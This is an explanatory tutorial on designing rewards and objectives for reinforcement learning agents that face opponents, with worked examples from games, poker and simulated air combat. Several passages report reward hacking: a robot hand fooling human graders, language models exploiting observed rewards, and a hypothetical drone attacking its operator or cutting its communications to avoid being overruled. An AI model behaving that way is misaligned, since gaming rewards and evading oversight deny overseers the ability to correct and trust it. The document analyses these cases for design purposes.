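# Designing objectives and rewards for learning agents that face adversaries

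## What rewards and objectives are, and what an opponent changes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number, called the reward, that grades the result, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. The successes cited in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) include programs that beat top professionals at Go and poker, and others that control the plasma in fusion reactors. Somebody has to design the reward, and the program learns whatever behaviour increases it, which may not be what the designer intended.

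Designing a reward gets harder in a contested environment, where someone else acts and adapts to make the program fail. Examples of such opponents include an opposing pilot in simulated air combat, an intruder in a computer network, and a person trying to talk a chatbot out of its rules. They can exploit any difference between the reward and the designer's intention.

### How an agent learns from reward

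The agent is the program being trained, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position of the pieces on a board or the list of machines on a network that an intruder controls. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The rule the agent uses to pick actions is its policy, which is usually a neural network that training adjusts. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the setup is a Markov decision process. Often the agent sees only part of the state. A network defender, for example, sees alerts and has to infer from them which machines the intruder controls.

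What the agent learns to collect is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that comes after 15 steps counts as 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86, and after 17 steps as 0.84, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. According to Murphy, setting γ = 1 − 1/T makes the agent plan over roughly T steps, so if a step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to about two seconds. Choosing γ is part of designing the goal. An agent with a two-second horizon has almost no reason to avoid a trap that closes a minute later, and a patient opponent can set such traps.

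Because chance affects the return, we compare policies by their expected return, called value. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a small example with a corridor of three cells. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the last cell gives a reward of 1, all other rewards are 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. From the middle cell, the value V of walking towards the end satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives about 0.98. From the first cell, the same calculation gives about 0.86. The first step never earns a reward itself, but it has value because of what it leads to. Working that out from experience is most of the difficulty of learning from reward.

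### The objective, the reward and the evaluation score

People tend to use "goal" for three separate things. The objective is what the designer wants achieved, whether or not anyone can measure it during training. The reward is the number the agent receives during training. The evaluation score is what the designer measures after training to find out whether the agent achieves the objective.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) recounts a robot-arm experiment in which the reward failed to match the objective. The objective was for a red Lego block to sit on top of a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. Picking up the block and placing it is hard, so the agent flipped it upside down instead, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward. A sensible evaluation score would be the share of trials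 that end with the red block on the blue one, and it would have stayed near zero while the reward looked good. *Specification gaming* lists two conditions that the reward left out: the top face has to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face has to line up with the top of the blue block. These conditions are very easy to miss until the agent's behavior makes them obvious.

The fault here lay in the reward, since the learning algorithm worked correctly. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) makes the general point that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the measure it optimises. Krakovna and colleagues add that a strong algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would have missed, so a reward that worked well enough with a weaker learner can fail with a better one, even if the reward itself hasn't changed.

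*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises logging the real measures of the task separately from the training reward. In its example, a drone collects its coverage reward by hovering near users while its battery drains to a dangerous level. The reward curve rises throughout, and only a separate battery log would show the problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) offers evidence for this advice. Its experiments gave language models an observed reward and also scored them on a safety objective that only the researchers could see. Leading models with no training on the tasks systematically scored high on the reward but poorly on the hidden objective, a failure that the reward alone would not have revealed. Further reinforcement learning did not correct it.

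One source of a good evaluation score is information that the agent lacks. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a theoretical paper on which goals a reward can express, treats the designer and the agent as separate observers and allows the designer to see more. A designer who runs a network simulator knows which machines the intruder controls, even if the defending agent sees only alerts. This advantage shrinks outside a simulator. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) points out that earlier methods for checking one reward function against another need a true reward as the baseline, and a designer who had the true reward would train on it. The paper instead checks how well a reward preserves people's preferences. This helps, but the evaluation score is still a proxy (a measurable stand-in for the objective) and can have errors of its own.

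### From one learner to a game

Garrido-Merchán adds an opponent to the Markov decision process by making two changes. At each step, the environment takes an action from every player and returns a reward to every player. The result is a Markov game. A two-player game is zero-sum if one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, as in chess or two-player poker with no house fee. Many real contests are only close to zero-sum. For example, a network defender who switches off every machine leaves the intruder with nothing, but also loses most of the network's usefulness.

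The best response to a fixed opponent policy is the policy that scores highest against it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone, so each policy is a best response to the others. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy is guaranteed to earn at least a certain amount on average, called the value of the game, against any opponent. Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) expresses it as the payoff that a best-responding opponent gets against the policy, minus the payoff that the opponent would get at equilibrium.

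Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to do by hand. Let a win pay 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and take a player who chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. An opponent has three pure options:

| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average gain per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 20% | 30% | −0.1 |
| Paper | 50% | 20% | +0.3 |
| Scissors | 30% | 50% | −0.2 |

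Paper is the best response to the 50-30-20 player, and mixing it with anything else lowers the gain. At equilibrium, both players choose each option a third of the time and average zero. So the exploitability of the 50-30-20 player is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 points a game.

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player has an exploitability of zero, but it also averages zero against everyone, including an opponent who always plays rock. A less cautious player could win a point every game against that opponent. Whether a designer wants the guarantee of not losing on average or the chance to win more depends on which opponents the agent will face, and the designer can't learn that from the mathematics.

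Published figures also need some care, because they can combine both players' shortfalls. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines NashConv as the sum of those shortfalls, and exploitability as NashConv divided by the number of players. If both players use the 50-30-20 mix, NashConv is 0.6 and exploitability is 0.3. If only one does and the other plays the equilibrium, the figures fall to 0.3 and 0.15, although the flawed player is exactly as beatable as before.

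### What an opponent changes

In rock-paper-scissors, a policy's average reward depends on the opponent, even though the rules and the reward function stay fixed. The 50-30-20 player averages 0.2 points a game against an opponent who always plays scissors. Once that opponent has learned to always play paper, the same player loses 0.3 points a game on average. If the player then learns to answer with scissors, the opponent's best response becomes rock, and this cycle can continue indefinitely. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses this game as its standard example of non-transitivity, in which one policy beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first, so the policies can't be ranked from worst to best.

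Garrido-Merchán proves that an agent whose opponents keep to fixed policies faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so the usual methods and their guarantees apply. If the opponents learn at the same time, the agent's environment keeps changing and the standard convergence guarantees no longer hold. A flat learning curve in such a run can mean that the players are cycling through strategies.

An opponent also makes it unclear what a score measures, because the return depends on both players' policies. Garrido-Merchán works through a two-state zero-sum game in which a particular pair of policies earns the first player a return of 6.71. The value of that game from the same starting point is 4.74, the most any policy can secure against an opponent who responds as well as possible. At least 1.97 of the return therefore came from the opponent's suboptimal play. Returns from self-play, in which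 an agent trains against copies of itself, have the same ambiguity.

An opponent also changes how a designer should treat uncertainty. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two actions can each produce an outcome worth 10. Action *b* succeeds with probability 0.7, and action *a* succeeds with a probability somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9. A designer who takes the midpoint of that range expects 7.5 from *a* and 7 from *b*, and prefers *a*. If an opponent chooses where in the range the probability falls, *a* is worth only 6 and *b* is the better choice. More data on how *a* performs on average would not settle the choice, because it depends on *a*'s worst case.

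The most damaging difference in practice is probably that an opponent can search for the agent's weaknesses. For example, a game-playing agent might collapse after one particular sequence of ten opposing moves, with four moves available each time. An opponent who has found the sequence will play it every game, but one who moves at random will play it about once in a million games (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576), so a designer who tests against random opponents will most likely never see it.

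Timbers and colleagues measured how much ordinary matches can understate an agent's weakness. They used a standard reinforcement learning method to train an agent for 100,000 games of Leduc poker, a miniature poker small enough for exact calculation. The agent lost 0.72 points a game to a strong opponent computed to play close to equilibrium. They then calculated the exact best response to the agent, meaning the strategy that would win the most against it. The best response gained 4.78 points over the two seats at the table, or 2.39 a seat, more than three times what the strong opponent had won. The same calculation for a player who picks moves at random gave 4.74, so the trained agent did slightly worse than random play when each faced its worst possible opponent.

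Leduc poker is a very small game, and the agent came from a method with no record of producing hard-to-exploit play in games with hidden cards, so we shouldn't expect a gap of the same size in other systems. Exploitability is also impractical to calculate exactly in large games such as two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. For large games, Timbers and colleagues freeze the policy being examined and train a second agent to beat it. The second agent's average winnings are a lower bound on what a perfect exploiter could win. They also warn against relying on exploitability alone. A strong chess program with one obscure losing line is as exploitable as a program that resigns on move one, so it makes sense to also measure how much training the exploiter needed.

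### Where the pressure enters

In the familiar case, the opponent acts inside the environment, as in all the examples so far. When the intruder moves to the machine that the defender has left unwatched, a policy that used to earn a good return stops earning it, but the reward still accurately reflects what happened.

An opponent can also corrupt what the agent or its grader observes. The grader is the program, model or person that decides what reward an attempt earns. Garrido-Merchán gives an example without an opponent, in which a sensor reports which of two rooms holds an object and is right 85% of the time. An agent that starts out thinking the rooms equally likely and gets two reports of "left" should be 97% sure that the object is in the left-hand room. That figure assumes that the sensor's errors are random and independent. An opponent who controls the readings can send "left" twice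 when the object is on the right, leaving the agent 97% sure of the wrong room. Deceiving the grader does more lasting damage. A false alert sends a network defender to the wrong machine once, but if a false entry in the grader's log causes the defender to be rewarded for going there, training makes the mistake a habit.

The remaining source of pressure is the agent's own training, which is a search for reward and will find any that is easy to earn, even without an opponent. Reward hacking is earning reward in a way that the designer did not intend and would not accept. Specification gaming, as Krakovna and colleagues define it, is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The flipped Lego block fits both descriptions, and many writers use the terms interchangeably. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*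 (2026) separates them, reserving "reward hacking" for what a model learns to exploit during training and studying specification gaming in models already in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits Skalse and colleagues with a formal definition of hackability, under which a reward function is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward.

These pressures overlap. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object and was rewarded by people watching through a camera. It learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the object. The agent's own search for reward had corrupted what the graders saw, even though nobody was attacking them. An opponent trained by reinforcement learning also has a reward, and may learn to collect it by exploiting a bug in the simulator. Training against such an opponent prepares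 the agent for an attack that will not occur outside the simulator.

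## Define success and the limits on how it may be reached

A designer who wants an agent to win has to decide which opponents it should beat, how much an occasional disaster matters, and what the agent must not do along the way. If the designer leaves any of these undecided, the agent's behaviour on that point will depend on what the reward happens to favour.

### Success against several opponents

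Suppose a designer has three trained policies and expects three kinds of opponent. A common opponent appears in 80% of matches. An evasive one, which avoids contact and waits for mistakes, appears in 15%. A specialist, which has practised one attack, appears in 5%. The table gives invented success rates, meaning the share of matches each policy wins.

| Policy | Common (0.80) | Evasive (0.15) | Specialist (0.05) |
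|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The best policy depends on how the designer combines the three columns. Here, s(π, o) is the success rate of policy π against opponent o, p(o) is that opponent's share of matches, and s*(o) is the highest success rate any candidate policy reaches against o.

| Objective | Formula | A | B | C | Best |
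|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | maximise Σₒ p(o) s(π, o) | 0.885 | 0.685 | 0.793 | A |
| Worst-case success | maximise minₒ s(π, o) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | B |
| Minimax regret | minimise maxₒ [s*(o) − s(π, o)] | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | C |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 10% | maximise the mean of s(π, o) over the worst 10% of matches | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.525 | B |

Policy A is the right choice if opponents keep turning up in these proportions and do no lasting damage when they win. That assumption is reasonable when opponents don't know which policy they face, but not once they can choose how to play, because others will copy a specialist that beats A nine times out of ten. The weights in the average are a forecast of opponents' behaviour, and deploying A could make that forecast wrong. If the specialist's share grows while the other two opponents keep their ratio, C's average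 overtakes A's when the specialist reaches about 25% of matches, and B's overtakes C's at about 54%.

Worst-case success is a suitable measure when opponents can study the policy, pick an attack and repeat it, or when a single defeat is unacceptable. In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy that maximises worst-case success over all possible opponents is an equilibrium policy. Here the minimum covers only three opponents, so B could score below 0.55 against a fourth trained to beat it.

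The worst case can also depend on an opponent that no policy can handle. Suppose A beats a new opponent 3% of the time, and B and C beat it 2%. A now has the best worst case by one percentage point, even though it still does very badly against the specialist.

Regret avoids this problem because it compares each policy with what was achievable against the same opponent. No policy's regret against the nearly unbeatable new opponent exceeds 0.01, so C remains the choice. C is never the worst policy by much against any opponent, and its regret never exceeds 0.20, which makes regret attractive when the designer has no trustworthy weights. But the choice depends on which policies are compared. Adding a policy D with success rates of 0.30, 0.95 and 0.10 raises the best achievable result against the evasive opponent to 0.95, even though nobody would deploy D. C's largest regret becomes 0.35 and B's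 becomes 0.30, so the choice moves from C to B.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages the worst share α of cases. In general it equals the largest value, over all thresholds c, of

c − (1/α) Σₒ p(o) max(0, c − s(π, o)).

The best threshold is the success rate at the edge of the worst share. At α = 5%, the worst cases are all the matches against the specialist, so CVaR agrees with the worst case. At 10%, half of them are matches against the evasive opponent, and A's figure is (0.10 + 0.80)/2 = 0.45. A and B tie at 20%, and A leads above that. Because the ranking depends on α, which CVaR doesn't determine, the designer has to decide how rare a failure must be before it stops mattering.

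CVaR also needs outcomes that vary by degree. All three policies lose more than 5% of their matches, so the worst 5% of each policy's matches are all defeats, and CVaR can't distinguish the policies. It works better on something like the number of hours an intruder controls a server.

If a designer can switch policies between matches, randomising between policies may give a lower largest regret than using any one policy alone. Picking A with probability 0.36 and B with probability 0.64 gives a largest regret of about 0.16, compared with 0.20 for C. This holds only if the opponent doesn't know in advance which policy it will meet.

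Objectives that depend on rare opponents are measured with the least data. In 1,000 matches drawn at the weights above, only 50 are against the specialist. A success rate near 0.5 measured over those 50 matches has a standard error of about 0.07, so the gap of 0.10 between B and C could easily be chance. It makes sense to test against each opponent equally often and apply the weights afterwards.

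### Safe play and exploitation in poker

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who uses the equilibrium mix only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock, but the player can win by accepting a little risk. If the player uses the equilibrium mix 80% of the time and plays paper the other 20%, they gain an average of 0.2 points a game against rock, but would lose an average of 0.2 points a game if the opponent switched to scissors.

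Poker offers a less trivial measurement. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained an agent that remembers earlier hands against the same opponent. One part of its neural network summarizes each finished hand, and another searches the summaries for the opponent's habits. The agent trained against strong versions of itself, a wider range of its older versions, and hand-written weak players, including a "maniac" that raises 95% of the time and a "folder" that gives up the hand 95% of the time when it can.

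The table shows average winnings per hand in Leduc poker. The last row shows the most that a perfect exploiter could win from each weak player, averaged across those players.

| Policy | Eight weak players used in training | Twelve unseen weak players |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium policy | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| AlphaExploitem, history hidden | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| AlphaExploitem, history visible | 1.10 | 1.16 |
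| Perfect exploiter | 1.53 | 1.92 |

Equilibrium play collected a little over a quarter of the available winnings. AlphaExploitem collected 72% against familiar opponents and 60% against unfamiliar ones, and the middle rows show that about half of its winnings depended on seeing past hands. It lost slightly against an equilibrium opponent.

This is good evidence that safe play can give up a lot of winnings against weak opponents. It is weaker evidence that the agent exploited them without risk. Nearly all the weak players followed fixed rules, and Murgoci and colleagues did not evaluate the agent against opponents that change their play in response. Breaking even with an equilibrium player is also a lenient test of safety. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock passes this test but loses every game to an opponent who always plays paper. The test is stricter in poker, where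 some blunders lose money even to an equilibrium player, but it doesn't measure how much a best response would win. An opponent who knew how the agent adapts could play like a maniac when little money is at stake, wait for the agent to adjust, and then exploit the adjustment in a hand with more at stake.

Exploiting opponents' weaknesses makes the most sense over many low-stakes encounters with opponents who are slow to change. A designer who expects a capable opponent to probe the agent should give up the gains from exploitation, or at least limit how far the agent may move from its safe policy.

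### What counts as a win

The success rates above count every win equally. Toubman (2020) started from the same assumption in *Calculated Moves*, a thesis on generating air-combat behaviour, and gave a reward of 1 for defeating the opponent and 0 otherwise. The Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin.

Rewarding an agent for its point margin can change which policy looks better. Suppose a cautious policy wins 90% of its matches by one point and loses the rest by one point, while a reckless policy wins 60% by 20 points and loses 40% by five. The reckless policy loses four times as often, but its average margin is 10 points, compared with 0.8 for the cautious one. Margin is the right objective if the points themselves have value, as money does in poker. If only the result matters, rewarding margin teaches the agent to take risks the designer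 doesn't want.

A designer may also care how the agent wins. In the simulated air combat of *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025), the attacking policy earns between 1 and 10 for destroying an enemy aircraft, with the most for doing so from directly behind. Being shot down gives a reward of −5. Suppose the agent has a certain kill from the least favoured angle, worth 1, but can instead manoeuvre for a kill from behind, with being shot down as the only other outcome. If the manoeuvre succeeds with probability p, its expected reward is 10p − 5(1 − p), which exceeds 1 when p is above 0.4. An agent that learned this reward perfectly would therefore give up a certain kill for a 45% chance of one from behind. It is easier to decide before training than after whether the objective should allow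 this.

### Whether the opponent's loss is the agent's gain

Greco, in *ACE*, a thesis that trained pairs of agents to dogfight in simulated F-16s, compared a zero-sum reward with one that scored each aircraft separately. The zero-sum version computed a score s for each aircraft from its position, aim and distance, and paid the first aircraft

r₀ = tanh(2(s₀ − s₁)),

while the second received −r₀. If one aircraft crashed, it lost 5,000 and the other gained 5,000. In the non-zero-sum version, a crash cost the same 5,000 but earned the opponent nothing. Each aircraft also received its own payments for hits, penalties for damage, low altitude and flying too far away, and a small charge for every step that passed.

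After training, Greco ran ten evaluation episodes with each pair. The zero-sum agents landed no shots. The non-zero-sum agents averaged 6.7 and 2.5 shots, and after much longer training they averaged 15.0 and 1.7. When each agent saw only its own aircraft's state, the zero-sum pair again landed none, and the non-zero-sum pair averaged 2.5 and 4.0.

Greco concludes that the non-zero-sum reward made the agents fight. The result is striking, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Each configuration had a single training run with one random seed, and the rewards differed in much more than whether they summed to zero. Both rewarded an aircraft for pointing at its opponent, but the zero-sum version gave its extra gun-zone bonus only when the opponent was within 900 metres and 15 degrees of the agent's nose. The other version used 1,500 metres and 30 degrees, and gave a reward of 30 for every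 hit. A larger target area with higher rewards might have produced shots under either scheme.

The reward for an opponent's crash may have mattered too. The zero-sum reward for an ordinary step is at most 1, so with Greco's discount factor of 0.99, an endless run of perfect steps is worth 100. An immediate crash by the opponent is worth fifty times that. Staying alive and waiting for the other aircraft to hit the ground could therefore be a sensible strategy, although Greco didn't test this explanation.

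A zero-sum objective is appropriate when only the result matters, as in chess. It suits real aircraft badly, because their owners also want them to survive. In Greco's zero-sum version, two aircraft that destroy each other at the same moment both receive 0, the same as in an even fight. In the non-zero-sum version they receive nearly 0, since the final hit adds 30 + 250 and being destroyed subtracts 30 + 250. Dropping the zero-sum form therefore doesn't by itself train an agent to protect its own aircraft. By contrast, under the reward used by Selmonaj and colleagues, each side in a simultaneous head-on kill gains 1 and loses 5, a net loss of 4.

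### Tasks with no winning state

Some contests, such as defending a network, never end in a win, because the intruder can come back the next day. In these contests, the designer has to define success over time, for example as the average cost per hour, the share of time that important machines are clean, or the time until the first break-in.

These measures can rank the same defenders differently. Over 1,000 hours, one defender suffers ten one-hour break-ins and another a single ten-hour break-in, so both keep the network clean 99% of the time. The first has done much worse if an intruder can steal the customer database in twenty minutes, but the second has if the damage comes from spreading slowly between machines. The definition of success must also include a minimum level of useful service, so that switching the network off doesn't count.

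The definition of success also includes the length of a training episode. If every episode stops after 100 steps, an intruder who gains a foothold at step 95 does almost no measurable harm before the episode ends, so the defender has little incentive to learn to prevent such intrusions. Network-defence experiments, which belong with the comparison of sparse and intermediate rewards, show how much the choice of reward matters here.

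### Winning in ways the designer would forbid

An agent may pursue success by any means the designer has not ruled out. For example, in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a 2020 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, companies entered agents that flew simulated F-16s armed only with a forward-facing gun. According to The Decoder's *Dogfight AI destroys Air Force pilots in VR test flight*, the agent from Heron Systems won the tournament and then beat an Air Force pilot in all five rounds. It had trained against more than 100 other agents. It also had direct access to the opposing aircraft's position and speed, while the pilot relied on a low-resolution headset.

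Heron's agent often fired head-on, with the two aircraft closing nose to nose. The tactic was effective, and the contest allowed it because its rules left out a restriction that matters to people who fly real aircraft. US Air Force training rules prohibit head-on attacks because of the risk of collision.

Learned air-combat agents have since flown a real aircraft. In 2023, DARPA and the Air Force tested them aboard the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board. Failing to write down a rule was harmless in 2020, but in real aircraft it can kill people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) describes a US programme that aims to field more than a thousand autonomous drones alongside crewed fighters, but still lists the move from simulation to real aircraft as an unsolved problem.

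A designer who wants to rule out head-on attacks can charge the agent for them, limit how often they occur, or make them impossible.

### A penalty sets a price

The simplest limit is a penalty in the reward. Suppose the agent receives 100 for a win and 0 for a loss, and loses 50 for committing a forbidden act. Committing the act then increases its expected reward whenever the act raises the chance of winning by more than 50/100, or 0.5.

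| Opponent | Chance of winning without the act | Chance with the act | Expected reward without | Expected reward with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.80 | 0.95 | 80 | 95 − 50 = 45 |
| Strong | 0.40 | 0.95 | 40 | 95 − 50 = 45 |

The agent follows the rule against the weak opponent and breaks it against the strong one, although the penalty is the same. Tests against only weak opponents would miss this failure. The designer would first see the agent break the rule when it faced a capable opponent, which is probably when breaking it matters most.

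An agent can also trade the penalties in published air-combat rewards against other terms. In the defensive policy of Selmonaj and colleagues, dropping below a safety altitude of 3 km subtracts 1 from the reward and being shot down subtracts 5. Leaving aside smaller terms, the agent gains from one step below the limit if that step lowers its chance of being shot down by more than 0.2. In Greco's non-zero-sum reward, flying fully upside down subtracts 0.4 a step and holding the opponent in the gun zone adds 4, so one step of good aim offsets ten steps of inverted flight. Either trade-off may be sensible, but the designer should work it out before calling the penalty a limit.

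In the worked example, a penalty above 100 is sure to outweigh the benefit of the act if it is always applied, and applied promptly, because no act can raise the chance of winning by more than 1. If the grader catches only 60% of violations, a penalty of 50 has an expected value of only 30. If a penalty of 50 comes 150 steps after the win and the discount factor is 0.99, its discounted value at the time of the win is about 11, which is low enough to make the act worthwhile against the weak opponent as well.

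Very large penalties also make agents overly cautious when they can break the rule by accident. With a penalty of 1,000, a legitimate manoeuvre that has a 3% chance of counting as a violation carries an expected penalty of 30. The agent will avoid it unless it raises the chance of winning by more than 30 percentage points. An opponent can exploit this by steering the fight towards situations where every good move risks a violation.

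### A constraint sets a quantity

Instead of guessing a price, the designer can say how much of the forbidden behaviour is tolerable. A constrained Markov decision process gives the agent a separate cost signal alongside the reward. If J(π) is the expected return of a policy and C(π) its expected total cost, the problem becomes:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the limit. Counting each violation as a cost of 1 and setting d = 0.05 allows an average of one violation in twenty matches.

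The usual way to solve this is with a Lagrangian, which turns the constraint back into a penalty whose size adjusts during training:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Training adjusts the policy to increase L and updates the multiplier λ by the rule λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)), where η is a small step size. While violations exceed the limit d, λ rises and the penalty for the forbidden act grows. When violations fall below the limit, λ falls too. Training thus finds a penalty that meets the limit the designer chose.

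This is an improvement, but C(π) is an average, so it hides what happens against rare opponents, as in the three-policy table. Suppose the strong opponent from the penalty example appears in 5% of training matches and the weak one in the rest. With λ at zero, the agent commits the forbidden act in every match, so λ rises. Once λ passes 15, it exceeds what the agent gains from the act against weak opponents, and the agent stops using it there. Violations fall to 5% of matches, which satisfies the constraint, so λ stops rising. The agent still gains 55 from the act against the strong opponent, so it commits the act in all of those matches. The final λ is barely above 15, well below the fixed penalty of 50 that had already failed to prevent the act.

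Setting a separate limit for each kind of opponent closes this gap. The multiplier for the strong opponent then has to rise to 55 before violations against it fall to one match in twenty. Where violations vary in severity, the designer can limit the CVaR of the cost instead of its mean, so that many clean episodes can't average out a few terrible ones.

Even then, the constraint applies only to the opponents in training. The multiplier stops changing when training ends, and nothing in the deployed policy checks whether it is still within the limit. Suppose a new opponent reduces the agent's chance of winning without the act to 0.20. The act now gains the agent 75, which is more than the penalty of 55 used in training. A Lagrangian constraint is therefore a good way to train an agent that usually stays within a limit, but a poor way to guarantee that it always will.

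### Removing the action

The strictest option is to make the forbidden action unavailable. The designer can delete it from the agent's list of choices, or place a filter between the agent and the controls that blocks or changes certain commands. The agent then can't take the action, however strong the opponent is and however much the action would help the agent win.

Greco's simulator uses several such filters alongside its penalties. The agent can set the throttle only between 0.4 and 0.9 of its range, which avoids settings that lead to stalls. If the aircraft still comes close to stalling, a filter enforces a minimum throttle and limits the elevator, the surface that raises or lowers the nose. If the aircraft banks too far, a filter rolls it back towards level flight. Another filter limits how quickly any command can change from one step to the next. The same filters apply to both aircraft,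 so neither gains an advantage from looser rules.

Filters work best when the designer can recognise forbidden behaviour from a single command. A throttle setting above 0.9 is easy to block. A head-on gun attack is harder, because it consists of ordinary turns followed by an ordinary shot. A filter could block the trigger whenever the aircraft are nose to nose, but it would rely on sensors to detect this, and an opponent who can mislead the sensors could stop the agent from firing. Blocking the shot also wouldn't prevent a collision, which was the original concern, because the agent could still fly straight at the other aircraft.

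An opponent can also exploit a predictable filter, because anyone who knows the bank limit knows which turns the agent can't follow. And an agent that learned behind a filter has little experience of the situations the filter prevented, so the designer can't safely remove it after training. These are reasons to train and test with the filter in place, but they don't outweigh its main advantage when a violation would be catastrophic and the designer can define it precisely.

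The three kinds of limit suit different problems. A penalty is enough when the designer would accept some of the behaviour, such as wasting ammunition, for a better chance of winning. A constraint suits behaviour that is tolerable at a low rate, and removal suits acts that no victory could justify.

### The drone that attacked its operator

A well-known story about a military drone shows what can go wrong when a designer relies on penalties for the last kind of act. The events never happened, even in simulation. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the story at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in 2023, and many outlets reported it as a real test. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military.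 PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* quotes him as saying, "We've never run that experiment".

In the summit report that Willison (2023) reproduces, the drone must find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator makes the final decision on each strike. Training has rewarded the drone for destroying sites, so it loses reward when the operator says "no-go", and it attacks the operator. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* continues Hamilton's account, in which the designers then deduct points for killing the operator, and the drone instead destroys the communication tower that carries the operator's orders.

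The story is not evidence about how any real system behaves, but its reasoning about rewards is sound, given its assumption that the agent earns reward for destroying a site whether or not the operator approves. Any way of avoiding a "no-go" decision can then increase its reward. Penalizing one way leaves the agent with an incentive to find another. The designers could add penalties for attacking the tower, and then the drone's own antenna, but there would always be other ways left.

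A better approach is to change what counts as success, so that only an approved strike earns reward. The drone then gains nothing by cutting the link to its operator, provided that silence doesn't count as approval. The designer could also build the weapon so that it can't fire without a fresh authorisation code from the operator. Even then, an agent rewarded only for approved strikes would have a reason to make targets look more convincing than they are. Neither a penalty for violence nor a lock on the weapon would prevent it from misleading the operator in this way.

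## Choose between sparse rewards and intermediate rewards

Once the designer has defined success, they need to turn it into a numerical reward. The agent receives a sparse reward only in the few states that matter, such as a win or a network free of intruders. This kind of reward can stay close to the objective, but the agent may never reach a state that earns it. A dense reward arrives at most steps and adds up many bonuses and penalties based on things that usually lead to success. The agent finds it more easily, but may learn to collect the bonuses without ever succeeding.

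### Why a rare reward is hard to learn from

An untrained agent acts roughly at random, and training makes the actions that earned more than usual more likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, training has no basis for favoring any action. Suppose a win takes twelve correct choices in a row, with three options each time. A random agent wins about once in 3¹² attempts, or roughly 530,000. With a small bonus after each correct choice, it would need about three tries to find each one, or a few dozen in total.

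Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, ran into this problem when they trained simulated bodies to wrestle, race and take penalty kicks. A kicker scores only if it reaches the ball and sends it past a defender into the goal. A humanoid that can't yet stand will almost never do that by accident, so it learns almost nothing from a reward for goals alone.

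When agents are rewarded only for winning, it is hard to tell which actions contributed to a win. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, a team of agents that played the video game Dota 2. Each agent makes about 20,000 decisions in a game of about 45 minutes, so a single reward at the end gives very little information about any one decision.

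The opponent also affects how much an agent can learn from a sparse reward. A reward for winning is most informative when the result is in doubt. If the opponent is so strong that the agent always loses, or so weak that the agent always wins, the agent gets the same reward whatever it does.

### A bonus can be worth more than the win

Adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping. It can easily change which behaviour is optimal. Suppose a win is worth 10 and ends the game, and the agent has to pass through a certain zone to get there. To encourage it, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for entering the zone. The agent can step out and back in again, collecting the bonus every second step. With a discount factor of 0.99, doing so forever is worth

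1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.9801) ≈ 50.

An agent that learns to maximize this reward perfectly will circle forever instead of winning. Shrinking the bonus stops the circling only if the bonus falls below about 0.2, which is 2% of the reward for winning. This is because each lap delays the win by two steps, which lowers its value by 10 × (1 − 0.99²), or about 0.2. An opponent who notices the habit can leave the zone undefended and use the time to win elsewhere.

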